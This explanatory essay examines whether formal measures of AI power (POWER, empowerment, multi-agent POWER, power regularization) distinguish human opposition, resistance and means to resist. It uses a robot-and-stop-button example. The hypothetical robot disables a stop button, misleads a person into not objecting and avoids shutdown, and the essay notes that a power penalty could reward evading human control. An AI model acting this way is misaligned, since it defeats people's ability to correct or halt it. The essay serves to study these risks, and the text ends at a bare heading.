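# How formal measures of AI power and side effects could represent human opposition

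## What opposition is, and what a formal measure would have to record

Formal measures of power and side effects are formulas that AI safety researchers use to score an AI system's situation. Some measure how well the system could pursue many different goals, or how many different futures it could bring about. Others measure how much the system changes what people can do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give two reasons for wanting such measures. Recognising an AI that is amassing power requires some way to measure power. And because human control can erode through many small, unremarkable transfers, someone has to track how much power people still have.

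Much of the worry about AI power is about conflict. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts a power-seeking AI with a nuclear meltdown. Contamination from a meltdown is hard to clean up, but its damage is passive and it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable AI with the wrong objectives would be working against people who don't want it to succeed. Those people are a large part of why the case is alarming, but it isn't obvious that formal measures of AI power represent them at all. A formula that counts the futures open to a robot might give the same number whether everyone in the building welcomes the robot's work or someone there is trying to stop it.

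### Wishes, acts and means

In ordinary use, "opposition" can refer to three things that a formula would have to treat separately. Suppose a landlord plans to fell a tree. A tenant may want the tree to stay, she may block the gate, and she may have a right of appeal that would halt the work if she used it. Here, *opposition* means only that a person wants an outcome other than the one the AI is bringing about, whether or not she acts on that wish. *Resistance* is what she does to stop or change the AI's course. Her *means to resist* are what she could do to stop the AI, whether or not she wants to stop it.

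Each can be present without the others. A tenant who hates the plan may say nothing because she fears eviction, while one who likes it still has the right to appeal. Someone may block the gate and achieve nothing because the landlord has already sent the workers round the back.

Political theorists have argued for a century about which of these belongs in the definition of power. Their definitions are a useful guide because several are nearly formulas.

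### Four definitions of power

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that a person in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. According to Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, this became the most widely used concept of power in the world. Anter takes the resistance to be only potential, although the word "despite" may suggest that somebody has to be resisting. He works from a newer translation, in which the powerful person enforces his will "even against resistance". The subject may hate the ruler or rebel against him, and the relationship lasts as long as the ruler would still prevail. Anter contrasts power in this sense with rulership, Weber's term for the chance that particular people will obey a command, because only rulership needs consent.

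The political scientist Robert Dahl left resistance out. In 1957 Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, started from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He turned this into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

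M = p₁ − p₂.

Dahl gives the example of a student called Jones, who has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request does not change that chance, so M is 0. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. M is negative when a request makes the requested act less likely, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

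The calculation does not include whether Jones minds. M is 0.98 whether he resents the threat or had meant to read the book for years and needed a push. Dahl did stipulate, however, that the relation holds only between people, so B cannot be an object such as a locked door. He granted that common speech allows power over objects, but thought that people gave him enough to study.

His phrase "would not otherwise do" has the known weakness of missing agents whose contribution was not needed for the outcome. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot, when any two of them would have been strong enough. The victim would still have died if any one of them had not pushed, so testing whether each assassin made a difference would miss that all three took part in the killing. Such a test would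 also miss the resistance of a person who presses a stop button when somebody else would have stopped the machine anyway.

In a footnote, Dahl mentions a rival measure by John French. French defined the power of A over B, with respect to some opinion, as the maximum force A can bring to bear on B minus the maximum resisting force B can mobilise in the opposite direction. B's means to resist are therefore a separate term in the formula, and they count even when B never uses them.

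Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, defined power in terms of interests. *Lukes on power* (2010), a commentary on his work, quotes him as saying that to exercise power over someone is to affect that person in a way that goes against his or her interests. Lukes emphasized that people's interests can differ from their wishes. He argued that power can shape what people believe and want, so that they never form an objection. Unlike Jones, who knows that he is under pressure, someone under this kind of power may feel none and may support an arrangement that works against her.

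An observer therefore cannot tell from a lack of objections alone whether people genuinely agree. Weber noted that whole groups may feign loyalty out of opportunism, and that people may submit from weakness because they have no acceptable alternative. These people are still opposed, in the sense used here, but do not resist. A person whose wishes someone else has reshaped is no longer opposed, and asking her what she wants will not reveal the reshaping.

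### Is resistance the mark of power over others?

Weber's definition founded a tradition that takes all social power to be power to overcome resistance. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, also places the political philosopher Brian Barry in this tradition. *Conversation analysis and power* describes a related literature that regards power *over* other people as necessarily conflictual and mostly uses "power over" as a synonym for domination.

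Teachers and parents show that power over others need not meet opposition. A teacher decides what thirty children read this term, and most of them happily go along with it. Weber remarked that the authority of parents and of the school extends to forming the character of the young, and Dahl's own illustrations of power are a teacher with his student and a father with his son. Some theorists conclude that conflict is only one form that power over others can take. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, which adopts a taxonomy by the philosopher Amy Allen, holds that such power is not always bad, and that domination and oppression are the kinds that unjustly harm people. Abizadeh likewise says that power over people may be welcome or beneficial to them.

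A defender of Weber could reply that although the children don't resist, the teacher would get her way if they did, and Weber's definition requires only the capacity to prevail. This reply works for most classrooms, but less well for Abizadeh's example of an old mafia boss who cannot leave his bed or take revenge any more. His henchmen have anticipated his wishes for so long that they cannot imagine doing otherwise. Outcomes still follow his wishes, though he could do nothing about a henchman who refused. Abizadeh's article also describes a prophet whose admirers serve her every wish before she is conscious of it, because they take joy in serving her.

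Like ordinary powerful people, the boss and the prophet pass a counterfactual test: if they favoured an outcome, it would come about. The test does not depend on what anyone currently wants. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but Abizadeh points out that he had it regardless, since he would have got his way had he chosen to. Means to resist are conditional in the same way. A woman with a working stop button can stop a robot even if she is happy with what it is doing.

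According to Kolodny, Abizadeh's earlier article "The Grammar of Social Power" defines an agent's social power over some type of outcome as the capacity to bring it about with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. The definition relates an agent, an outcome, helpers and resisters. Power despite resistance is then only one distinct component of social power. Kolodny would drop resistance from the definition and replace the resisters with "patients", people whom the exercise of power affects, whatever they think about it.

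The case of the bedridden boss is a strong argument that a person can have power over others even if no one resists, and even if that person could not overcome resistance.

 

That conclusion is a reason for a formal measure to record resistance separately. Kolodny's list of people affected would include both the pupil who is glad of the lesson and the pupil who resists it, without distinguishing them, and Carlsmith's worry depends on that difference.

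### The vocabulary of the formal models

Most of the measures use a model that moves forward in steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, a description of everything about it that affects what happens next. An agent chooses an *action*, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. An agent's *policy* gives the probability that it will choose each action in each state. If there are several agents, the next state depends on all their actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a model with one robot and one human, who choose at the same moment. The human's policy depends on her goal as well as on the state. The robot cannot observe her goal, so its policy depends only on the state.

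A *reward* function assigns numbers to states and stands for what an agent is after. The agent tries to make its total reward as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. *Attainable utility* is the most value an agent can expect, for a given goal, from its present situation. In symbols, for a reward function R and a state s,

V(s) = max over policies of the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …,

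where s₀ is the present state s, the later states are those that follow under the policy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future.

Suppose a traveller values a day at the coast at 10 and a day at the market at 4, and has time to queue for only one bus. The coast bus comes on half of all days, and the market bus comes every day. Her best plan is to queue for the coast bus, which is worth 5 on average, so her attainable utility is 5. If the company cancels the coast bus, her attainable utility drops to 4. A traveller who cares only about the market loses nothing. Attainable utility is always relative to a goal. POWER, the measure Turner and colleagues use in their power-seeking theorems, deals with this by averaging over many possible goals.

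*Empowerment* needs no goal at all. It treats an agent's surroundings as a communication channel, with actions going in and future states coming out. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the greatest amount of information, in bits, that its actions could carry about future states:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the future state S′, and the maximum is over every way of choosing actions. When each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. A panel of eight switches, each lighting a different lamp, gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If an electrician rewires the panel so that every switch lights the same lamp, the person using it still has eight actions, but her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

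Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add two details that matter when a person and a robot share a building. The maximum in the formula is used to score the state, not to predict what the agent will do. They also calculate the human's empowerment by averaging over the robot's actions, which makes the robot's policy part of the channel that her actions pass through.

This vocabulary separates the three things people conflate when they talk about opposition. A person's opposition is represented in her reward function, which ranks some other outcome above the one the AI is bringing about. Her resistance is represented in her policy. Her means to resist are represented in the actions open to her and in the transition rule, which determines whether those actions have any effect. A formula whose only inputs are the robot's actions and the transition rule therefore cannot depend directly on her wishes. Her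 wishes can affect its result only if they change what she does and the modeller has included her behaviour in the transition rule. Lukes's case is harder to represent because it requires comparing what she wants now with what she would have wanted without the AI's influence, and a single reward function holds only one set of wishes.

### A robot, a woman and a stop button

A small example makes it possible to compare the measures. The example and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the works cited.

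A robot can store boxes in room A, room B or room C, or it can switch itself off, an outcome called S. A woman in the building has a stop button. If she presses it while the robot is heading for C, the robot ends in S. The button has no effect if the robot is heading for A or B.

The woman is either opposed or content. Both versions of her value S at 0.6, but the opposed woman values boxes in C at 0 and the content woman values them at 1. Both also value a robot that was never switched on at 0.6, so a robot that ends in S leaves either woman as well off as if it had never been switched on.

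Five versions of the building differ in who is there and in what she wants, does and can do.

| Version | Who is there | Value of C to her | Stop button | Result when the robot heads for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The content woman | 1 | Works; she never presses it | Boxes in C |
| Opposed | The opposed woman | 0 | Works; she presses it | S |
| Locked door | Nobody | None | None; C is locked, and trying the door ends in S | S |
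| Cut wire | Either woman | 0 or 1 | Dead, because the robot has cut the wire | Boxes in C |
| Misled | The opposed woman, whom the robot has misled into contentment | 1 as she now sees it, 0 before | Works; she no longer wants to press it | Boxes in C |

### The four questions

The same four questions apply to every measure.

1. *Does the score change with the person's wishes?* The content and opposed versions test this. The robot, the rooms and the button are identical in both, and the women differ in what they want and in what they therefore do. A change in the score is not yet proof that wishes matter to it, since the pressing alone might account for the change.

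2. *Does the score tell a resisting person from a locked door?* The test is to compare the opposed version with the locked door. In both, a robot that heads for C ends in S. A door has no wishes, though, while a woman who presses a button gives evidence of hers. The off-switch game, a model in which a robot may wait and let a human decide whether to stop it, relies on that evidence.

3. *Does the score fall when the person loses means to resist?* The cut wire tests this, and it does so most cleanly with the content woman. She was never going to press the button, so the wire changes nothing that happens and only removes something she could have done. With the opposed woman, the cut wire also changes where the boxes end up. A fall is the right response for a score of human power. A score of the robot's own power, or a penalty on its side effects, would register the same loss by rising.

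4. *Does the score change when the AI has led the person not to object?* Here the comparison is between the misled version and the content one. Both women now value C at 1, both have a working button, and neither presses it. Any score that depends only on present wishes, present behaviour and present means must come out the same for the two of them. To separate them, a measure would need some access to how the misled woman came to want what she wants, or to what she would have wanted if the robot had left her alone.

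## The power-seeking theorems: a resisting person as part of the environment

POWER grew out of a dispute about whether capable AI systems would seek power. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others had argued that they would, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. Critics replied that they were projecting human drives onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved mathematically that in many model worlds, an agent that pursues its goal as well as possible will tend to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. This tendency comes from the layout of the world, so the proof doesn't need to assume human-like drives.

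### From attainable utility to POWER

Turner and colleagues model a single agent in a world with finitely many states and actions. They fix the transition function T but leave the reward function open, so they can compare how an agent would act under many different goals in the same world.

In the power-seeking theorems, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A natural first attempt at measuring it is to average attainable utility, V*(s), over many reward functions R, but this average has two faults. It gives the agent credit for the reward of its current state, which it cannot change. A prisoner whose cell had a fine view would score higher because of the view. The average also grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step collects a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999.

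The definition of POWER repairs both faults:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution the modeller chooses. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, here the view from the cell. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore the reward per step that the agent can expect to secure from the next step onwards, averaged over the goals it might have.

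Suppose the modeller gives every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets that state's reward, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which raises the average to 2/3. Turner and colleagues also work out an intermediate case, in which the agent can stay in one state or visit another but cannot remain there. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is near 0, the agent cares almost only about the next step, and its POWER is close to 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes very patient, and its POWER falls towards 7/12 because it can visit the other state only every second step.

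### Why more options tend to mean more POWER

POWER depends on which goals the modeller includes. If the only goal is to be switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore used symmetry to compare states in a way that doesn't depend on one distribution of goals.

The power-seeking theorems describe an agent's options from a state as the set of visit patterns it can produce from there. A visit pattern records how often a policy leads the agent to each state, with later visits counting for less. The options from a state s *contain a copy of* the options from a state s′ if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every pattern available from s′ into one available from s.

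In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Alex Turner gives the example of a shopping trip. You can ring a friend to ask for a lift, or ring to say that you hate them. After the insult you can still go shopping, but your friend will not drive you. The options after asking for a lift contain a copy of the options after the insult, plus some others.

"For most reward functions" also has a technical meaning. Any reward function has a set of versions, made by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. State s has more POWER than s′ for most reward functions if, whichever reward function you start with, at least as many of its versions give s more POWER as give s′ more. This holds when the options from s contain a copy of those from s′, because each version that favours s′ then has its own partner, with some rewards swapped, that favours s.

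Suppose an agent is at a fork and can reach the states beyond it only by taking one of two branches. If one branch's options contain a copy of the other's, the same argument shows that taking the branch with more options is optimal for most reward functions.

The condition about the fork matters because gaining POWER can delay an agent without helping it reach its goal. Turner describes someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. An upgrade would add that place and so increase his POWER, but unless he wants to go there, he does better to skip the upgrade and teleport immediately. Turner and colleagues prove that an action can lead to more POWER and still be optimal for only a minority of reward functions.

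### How shutdown enters

In these models, shutdown is usually a state that an agent can enter but never leave. Turner and colleagues prove that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any given state of this kind if there are others they could settle in. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, without its usual scoring. A ghost is about to catch the player, which would end the game. If the player moves away, many later endings remain possible, and most reward functions assign the highest reward to one of those.

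The result therefore depends on the number of end states, which the modeller partly chooses. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Turner what would happen if every game ended on the same blank screen. Turner agreed that agents of this type would then have no general tendency to stay alive.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point with a problem he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which an agent might do nothing except count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender could reply that a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same. But Thorstad thinks a defender who says this gives up the counting argument that made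 shutdown look unattractive. I think this is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use the theorems to estimate how likely real behaviour is. It also matters for modelling a person with a stop button, because the modeller has to decide how many states represent being stopped.

### The only place for a person

Nothing in this set-up is a second agent. A modeller who wants to include a woman with a stop button has to build her into the transition function. To do so, the modeller starts from a fuller description in which the next state depends on the robot's action a and on the woman's action b. The human model, π(b | s), gives the probability that she takes action b in state s. Averaging over her actions gives

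T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where P(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of next state s′ given what both of them do. This is the averaging that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use for a human's empowerment, with the roles reversed.

Once the modeller has taken the sum, the woman's action b no longer appears. Suppose she stops the robot seven out of ten times it heads for room C. A door that jams as often and sends the robot into the same state gives the same T. Any score the modeller calculates from T alone must therefore be the same for the woman and the door.

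The friend in Turner's shopping example is also treated as part of the environment. The insult matters only because the caller loses a lift, and a flat battery in the friend's car would remove the same options. In the interview, Turner acknowledges a similar gap in attainable utility preservation, his penalty on side effects, which does not distinguish a human correcting the agent from wind blowing through a door.

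The averaging also limits what the woman can react to. POWER is an average over the robot's possible goals, and T stays the same for all of them. So the woman presses the button equally often whether the robot wants boxes in C to keep them dry or to block a fire exit. She can respond to the robot's actions, but to its purpose only if that leaves some trace in the state. People often object to purposes, so this leaves out much ordinary opposition.

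A different formal framework does not necessarily help. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees because he wants to assume less about an agent's goals and surroundings. His trees contain only the agent's choices and chance events with fixed probabilities, so another person's decision has to appear as a chance event.

### Scoring the robot and the woman

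To calculate POWER for the robot with the boxes, suppose that each end state takes one step to reach and then lasts forever. The modeller draws the reward of every state independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the robot goes to the end state with the highest reward. With n reachable end states, the chance that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, so the average highest reward is n/(n + 1). This is the robot's POWER for every value of γ.

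*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, explains that the robot's own empowerment is log₂ n. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) includes a short proof. The robot's actions determine its end state, so the information they carry about the end state equals the uncertainty about it. That uncertainty is greatest, at log₂ n bits, when the robot is equally likely to go to each of the n states it can reach.

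The scores below are illustrative arithmetic from the two definitions.

| Version | End states the robot can reach | POWER | Robot's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A, B, C, S | 4/5 | 2 bits |
| Opposed | A, B, S | 3/4 | 1.585 bits |
| Locked door | A, B, S | 3/4 | 1.585 bits |
| Cut wire | A, B, C, S | 4/5 | 2 bits |
| Misled | A, B, C, S | 4/5 | 2 bits |

The person's wishes change POWER only if they change what she does. POWER falls from 4/5 with the content woman to 3/4 with the opposed one because the opposed woman presses the button. If she hated the plan but was too frightened to press the button, the robot could reach C and its POWER would be 4/5.

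These measures do not distinguish a resisting person from a locked door. Both obstacles remove room C from the robot's options, so both scores are the same in the two versions. Adding probabilities doesn't change this. The robot's POWER is about 0.765 whether the woman presses the button half the time or the lock jams half the time.

*Does it register the loss of means to resist?* A measure of the robot's own power should rise when the woman loses the means to resist. If she is opposed, cutting the wire raises POWER from 3/4 to 4/5. If she is content, cutting it changes nothing, since she was never going to press the button. The robot's POWER is therefore the same whether she consents or can no longer object. Weber's definition of power would separate these cases. Once the robot has cut the wire, it can put boxes in C despite any resistance she offers, but while the button works it can do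 so only as long as she agrees.

*Does it detect that someone was led not to object?* The score is the same whether the woman is misled or content. If the robot starts with an opposed woman, then misleading her, cutting her wire and giving her an honest reason to change her mind are all worth exactly the same to the robot, and each has the same effect as unlocking a door.

Two features of POWER make even the fall from 4/5 to 3/4 less reliable than it looks. First, POWER depends on how the modeller divides outcomes into states. The example counts S as one state whether the robot switches itself off or the woman stops it, but a modeller could reasonably count these as two. The opposed version would then have four end states, and the robot's POWER would return to 4/5 although it still could not get a single box into C. This is a small version of the problem with Dreamland. Second, the reward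 for being stopped is drawn at random like any other, so on average the robot does no worse by being stopped than by succeeding.

The other feature is that POWER assumes the robot always finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues recognise that this can give strange results. For example, there is a policy under which you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Suppose some particular sequence of words would talk the opposed woman out of pressing the button. If the model lets the robot speak them, its POWER includes room C even if the robot would never find those words in practice, so the woman is treated as something like a combination lock. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent actually knows. On that version, the robot's score would rise as it learned how to overcome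 her opposition.

### Does more POWER for an AI mean less for people?

Turner and colleagues connect their results to conflict with humans. Their theorems suggest that if a deployed agent of the kind they study misbehaved and its designers tried to deactivate it, the agent would generally prevent this if it physically could. They also conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

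Turner and colleagues have not proved that last step and present it as an extrapolation. Their model contains no other agents who could suffer the detriment. They say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, states the connection more strongly. He writes that since most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent would very probably resist correction. He also extends the theorems from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures, which answers the complaint that no real system is optimal. But the claim about conflict depends on human goals, which the theorems don't include. His introduction also assumes that AI systems with the wrong objectives would compete with people for limited resources. Both assumptions may well be true, but they need separate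 arguments.

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent can seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense without seeking to disempower humanity. The case for existential risk depends on the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some goals far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent gains power when it becomes better placed to achieve its own goals, whatever they are. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for example by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

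Thorstad is right about what follows from the definition, and the robot's scores support this. Its POWER rises from 3/4 to 4/5 whether it cuts the opposed woman's wire or honestly persuades her, even though cutting the wire takes away her means to resist and persuasion takes nothing from her. His objection shows that the harm from POWER-seeking depends on facts about other people that POWER leaves out, not that POWER-seeking is harmless.

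Turner thinks those facts often point towards conflict. Filan suggested to him that power is not always zero-sum, since someone who invents the computer and sells copies gives everyone new abilities. Turner replied that he had no formal answer for such cases, but he expected that people already compete hard for power, so many of the straightforward ways for an AI to gain it would involve taking it from someone. This judgement is plausible, but testing it formally would require a model in which the other people can gain and lose power too. Turner had supervised some preliminary work on a version of POWER with several players.

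Turner describes the question behind the paper as what optimal behaviour tends to look like. Predicting what agents seek does not require describing how an agent relates to the people around it, so it would be unfair to fault the theorems for leaving that out. For that purpose, treating a person and a lock alike may even be accurate, because an agent that cares only about its end state has no reason to distinguish between them.

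Suppose the robot must choose between two equally long corridors while the opposed woman waits at her button. One corridor runs past the wire, so the robot can cut it without losing time. That corridor leads to four possible end states and the other to three. If we ignore any reward in the corridors themselves, the corridor past the wire is optimal for every reward function, and it is the only optimal choice whenever C has the highest reward, which happens a quarter of the time. If cutting the wire took an extra, unrewarded step, only a robot for which C had the highest reward would cut it. Both predictions stay the same if a lock replaces the woman and a key hanging in the corridor replaces the wire.

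## Power measured against people who respond

A measure that counts an agent's options includes other people's willingness to defer as part of the agent's own power. Tarsney illustrates this with friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, and he calls its power absolute when it can bring about any outcome with certainty. By this standard, every friend has absolute power over the pizza.

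Several people can have absolute power over the same thing because the measure tests one friend at a time. It varies what she asks for and holds fixed how everyone else is disposed to react, just as the power-seeking theorems hold the woman with the stop button fixed inside the transition function. If two friends asked for different pizzas at once, at least one would not get her way, but neither friend's score includes that case.

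Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and will not defer to each other, because one person can get the outcome she wants only if the other lacks the power to prevent it. An agent that seeks power will then also seek, to some extent, to disempower others. He leaves the formal investigation of this to future work, but some of the tools for it already existed.

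### POWER with several players

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends POWER to games in which every player has goals. Its example is a team working on a joint project, where each member has her own idea of a good result. Your POWER is highest if your teammates all carry out your wishes and lowest if they all sabotage you. Most real teams are somewhere in between.

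In the formal version, each player first receives a *type*, which determines what she wants. The players then act at the same moment. A player's *strategy* says what she does for each type she might have. If σ is the list of everyone's strategies, the POWER of player i is

POWER(i, σ) = E over t of [max over a of f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)],

where t is her type, a is her action, σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and f is the reward she can expect given all three. In words, it is the best she could do against what the others are actually doing, averaged over the goals she might have.

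The main result concerns *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so one player's gain is another's loss. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already giving the best reply to the others.

A player's best action earns her at least as much as the action she takes, so her POWER is at least her expected reward. The expected rewards add up to c, so the POWERs add up to c or more. The total exceeds c only when some player could expect a higher reward from a different action. Suppose two people each show one side of a coin, and the first wins 1 if the sides match while the second wins 1 if they differ, so c is 1. If both always show heads, the first player wins, so her POWER is 1. The second could win by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1, and the total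 is 2. If both toss their coins instead, neither can expect more than 1/2 from any action, and the total drops to 1.

Stavrianos and Turner think this suggests that one player tends to gain POWER at another's expense, a principle they call power-scarcity. Scarcity should increase as agents get smarter, because they make fewer mistakes that others can exploit. But the proof covers only games of pure conflict. When players have identical rewards, Stavrianos and Turner suspect that everyone's POWER can reach its best case together. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats these cases as the two ends of a general relationship between how well agents' goals agree and how scarce POWER is. Turner later added a warning to the original write-up that it is a mistake to think of reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, so the theorem is safer as a claim about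 idealised players than about trained systems.

In the example of the robot and the boxes, this definition doesn't change the robot's scores, because it still holds the woman's behaviour fixed, but it adds a score for her. Suppose the robot always heads for room C, and the woman's rewards for C and S are drawn at random between 0 and 1. With a working button she can choose between the two outcomes, so her POWER is 2/3. After the robot cuts the wire she gets C whatever she does, and her POWER falls to 1/2. (These figures, like all the scores for the example below, are illustrative.) The fall is the same whether she is content or opposed, because POWER averages over all the goals she might have.

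This is the right response to losing the means to resist, but it depends on the robot's current plan. If the robot always heads for A, her POWER is 1/2 with or without the wire. The robot could cut the wire while storing boxes in A, without affecting her score, and then turn to C.

### A simulated human and a simulated AI

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) calculated POWER for two agents on a small grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They first trained the human agent on many randomly drawn reward functions, as if it were alone, so that it learned a best policy for each. They then froze those policies and trained the AI agent against them. They chose this order because they assumed that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed by comparison. The human agent's POWER is the average value that its frozen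 policies achieve once the AI has adapted to them.

An earlier experiment in the same series used a 3-by-3 grid and varied the correlation between the two agents' goals. The experimenters set this correlation by changing how often they drew one reward function for both agents rather than two independent ones. They compared the two agents' POWER across all 81 combinations of positions. When the goals were identical, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was exactly 1. The human's POWER was even slightly higher with the AI in the central square and herself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI used the good position better than she could. When the goals were independent, the POWER correlation was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. The POWER correlation reached zero when the correlation between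 the goals was about 0.2, although that threshold depends on how the experimenters mixed the two kinds of draw.

Harris and Suo then moved to a maze with 31 squares and kept the goals independent. When the agents could pass through each other, the correlation was −0.54 for short-sighted agents, which cared mostly about the next few steps, and −0.32 for far-sighted ones. When a new rule stopped the agents from sharing a square, the correlation became −0.45 for both, so the rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents and increased it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so they had a shared interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI had its highest POWER when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared rather suddenly, once the discount factor γ rose above about 0.9.

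Harris regards the results of the series as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. They show that two agents with unrelated goals can end up competing for positions, which the single-agent theorems could not show. But two features of the set-up make conflict more likely. Rewards depend on the positions of both agents, so the human's random goals include arbitrary preferences about where the AI stands. The human also never adapts to the AI, which exploits the habits she learned before it arrived.

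Because the human's policies are frozen, "human POWER" here means the value she gets by following them, whereas Stavrianos and Turner count the best she could get. A stop button she had never learned to press would add nothing to her score, so the score wouldn't fall if the AI disabled it. The closest thing to opposition in these experiments is the correlation between the two agents' goals, which the experimenters choose rather than learn from POWER.

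### The damage another agent could do

A different approach is to ask how much harm one agent could do to another. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define the power of agent j over agent i as the reward that i would lose if j turned against it for a single step:

power of j over i = (i's expected reward if everyone carries on) − (i's expected reward if j takes the action that is worst for i, after which everyone carries on).

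Power here is relative to what j could do instead. If i loses exactly 10 whatever j does, j has no power over i.

Li and Dennis study teams where one member's failure could ruin everyone's work. They reduce each agent's reward by a weight λ times the power that others have over that agent. In one of their small games, two players earn 3 each if both choose X, but a player who has chosen X gets nothing if the other attacks. Choosing Y gives 2 whatever the other player does. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ, so an agent should choose Y once λ is greater than 1/3.

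The penalty on power also applies in every situation, including those that arise only after a teammate has misbehaved. If it applied only at the start, agents would stop guarding against a teammate as soon as that teammate misbehaved, which is the opposite of what a sensible team would do.

They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a nearby pot, and each also has a private pot further away. Nobody can take an ingredient out of a pot, so one tomato in the shared pot can spoil an onion soup. The most productive plan makes nine soups, with one cook using the shared pot and the other using a private one. If both use their private pots, they make eight, but neither can spoil the other's work.

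Agents trained only on the task earned about 105, and the total power over them during a game was 217 for one agent and 204 for the other. With λ at 0.25, agents trained directly on the penalised reward earned about 94, and the power over them fell to 86 and 77. In a second version, mixing ingredients caused an explosion that reduced the reward by 100,000. The power over the agents trained only on the task then averaged roughly 140,000 and 242,000, with very large differences between runs, partly because either cook might end up at the shared pot. The penalty lowered these averages to 138 and 132, and again reduced the task reward by about a tenth. A second training method, which occasionally let an adversary take over a teammate's action, did not reliably remove the risk in this version.

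The measure works well for a team, where the normal plan is to cooperate, but not for a conflict that is already under way. Suppose the robot heads for C, and gets 1 for boxes in C and 0 for being stopped. The content woman doesn't press the button, but she could, so her power over the robot is 1 − 0 = 1. The opposed woman does press it. The robot already gets 0 and she can't lower that, so her power is 0 − 0 = 0. If the robot has cut the wire, it gets 1 whether or not she presses the button, so her power is 1 − 1 = 0. A woman who is successfully stopping the robot therefore gets the same score as a woman whose button doesn't work.

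The penalty could also encourage a robot to evade human control. If one of its teammates were a person with a stop button, her ability to halt the robot would count as power over it, and training would reward the robot for reducing that power. The robot would then have a reason to work where her button has no effect, just as the simulated cooks retreated to their private pots.

### What an agent can guarantee

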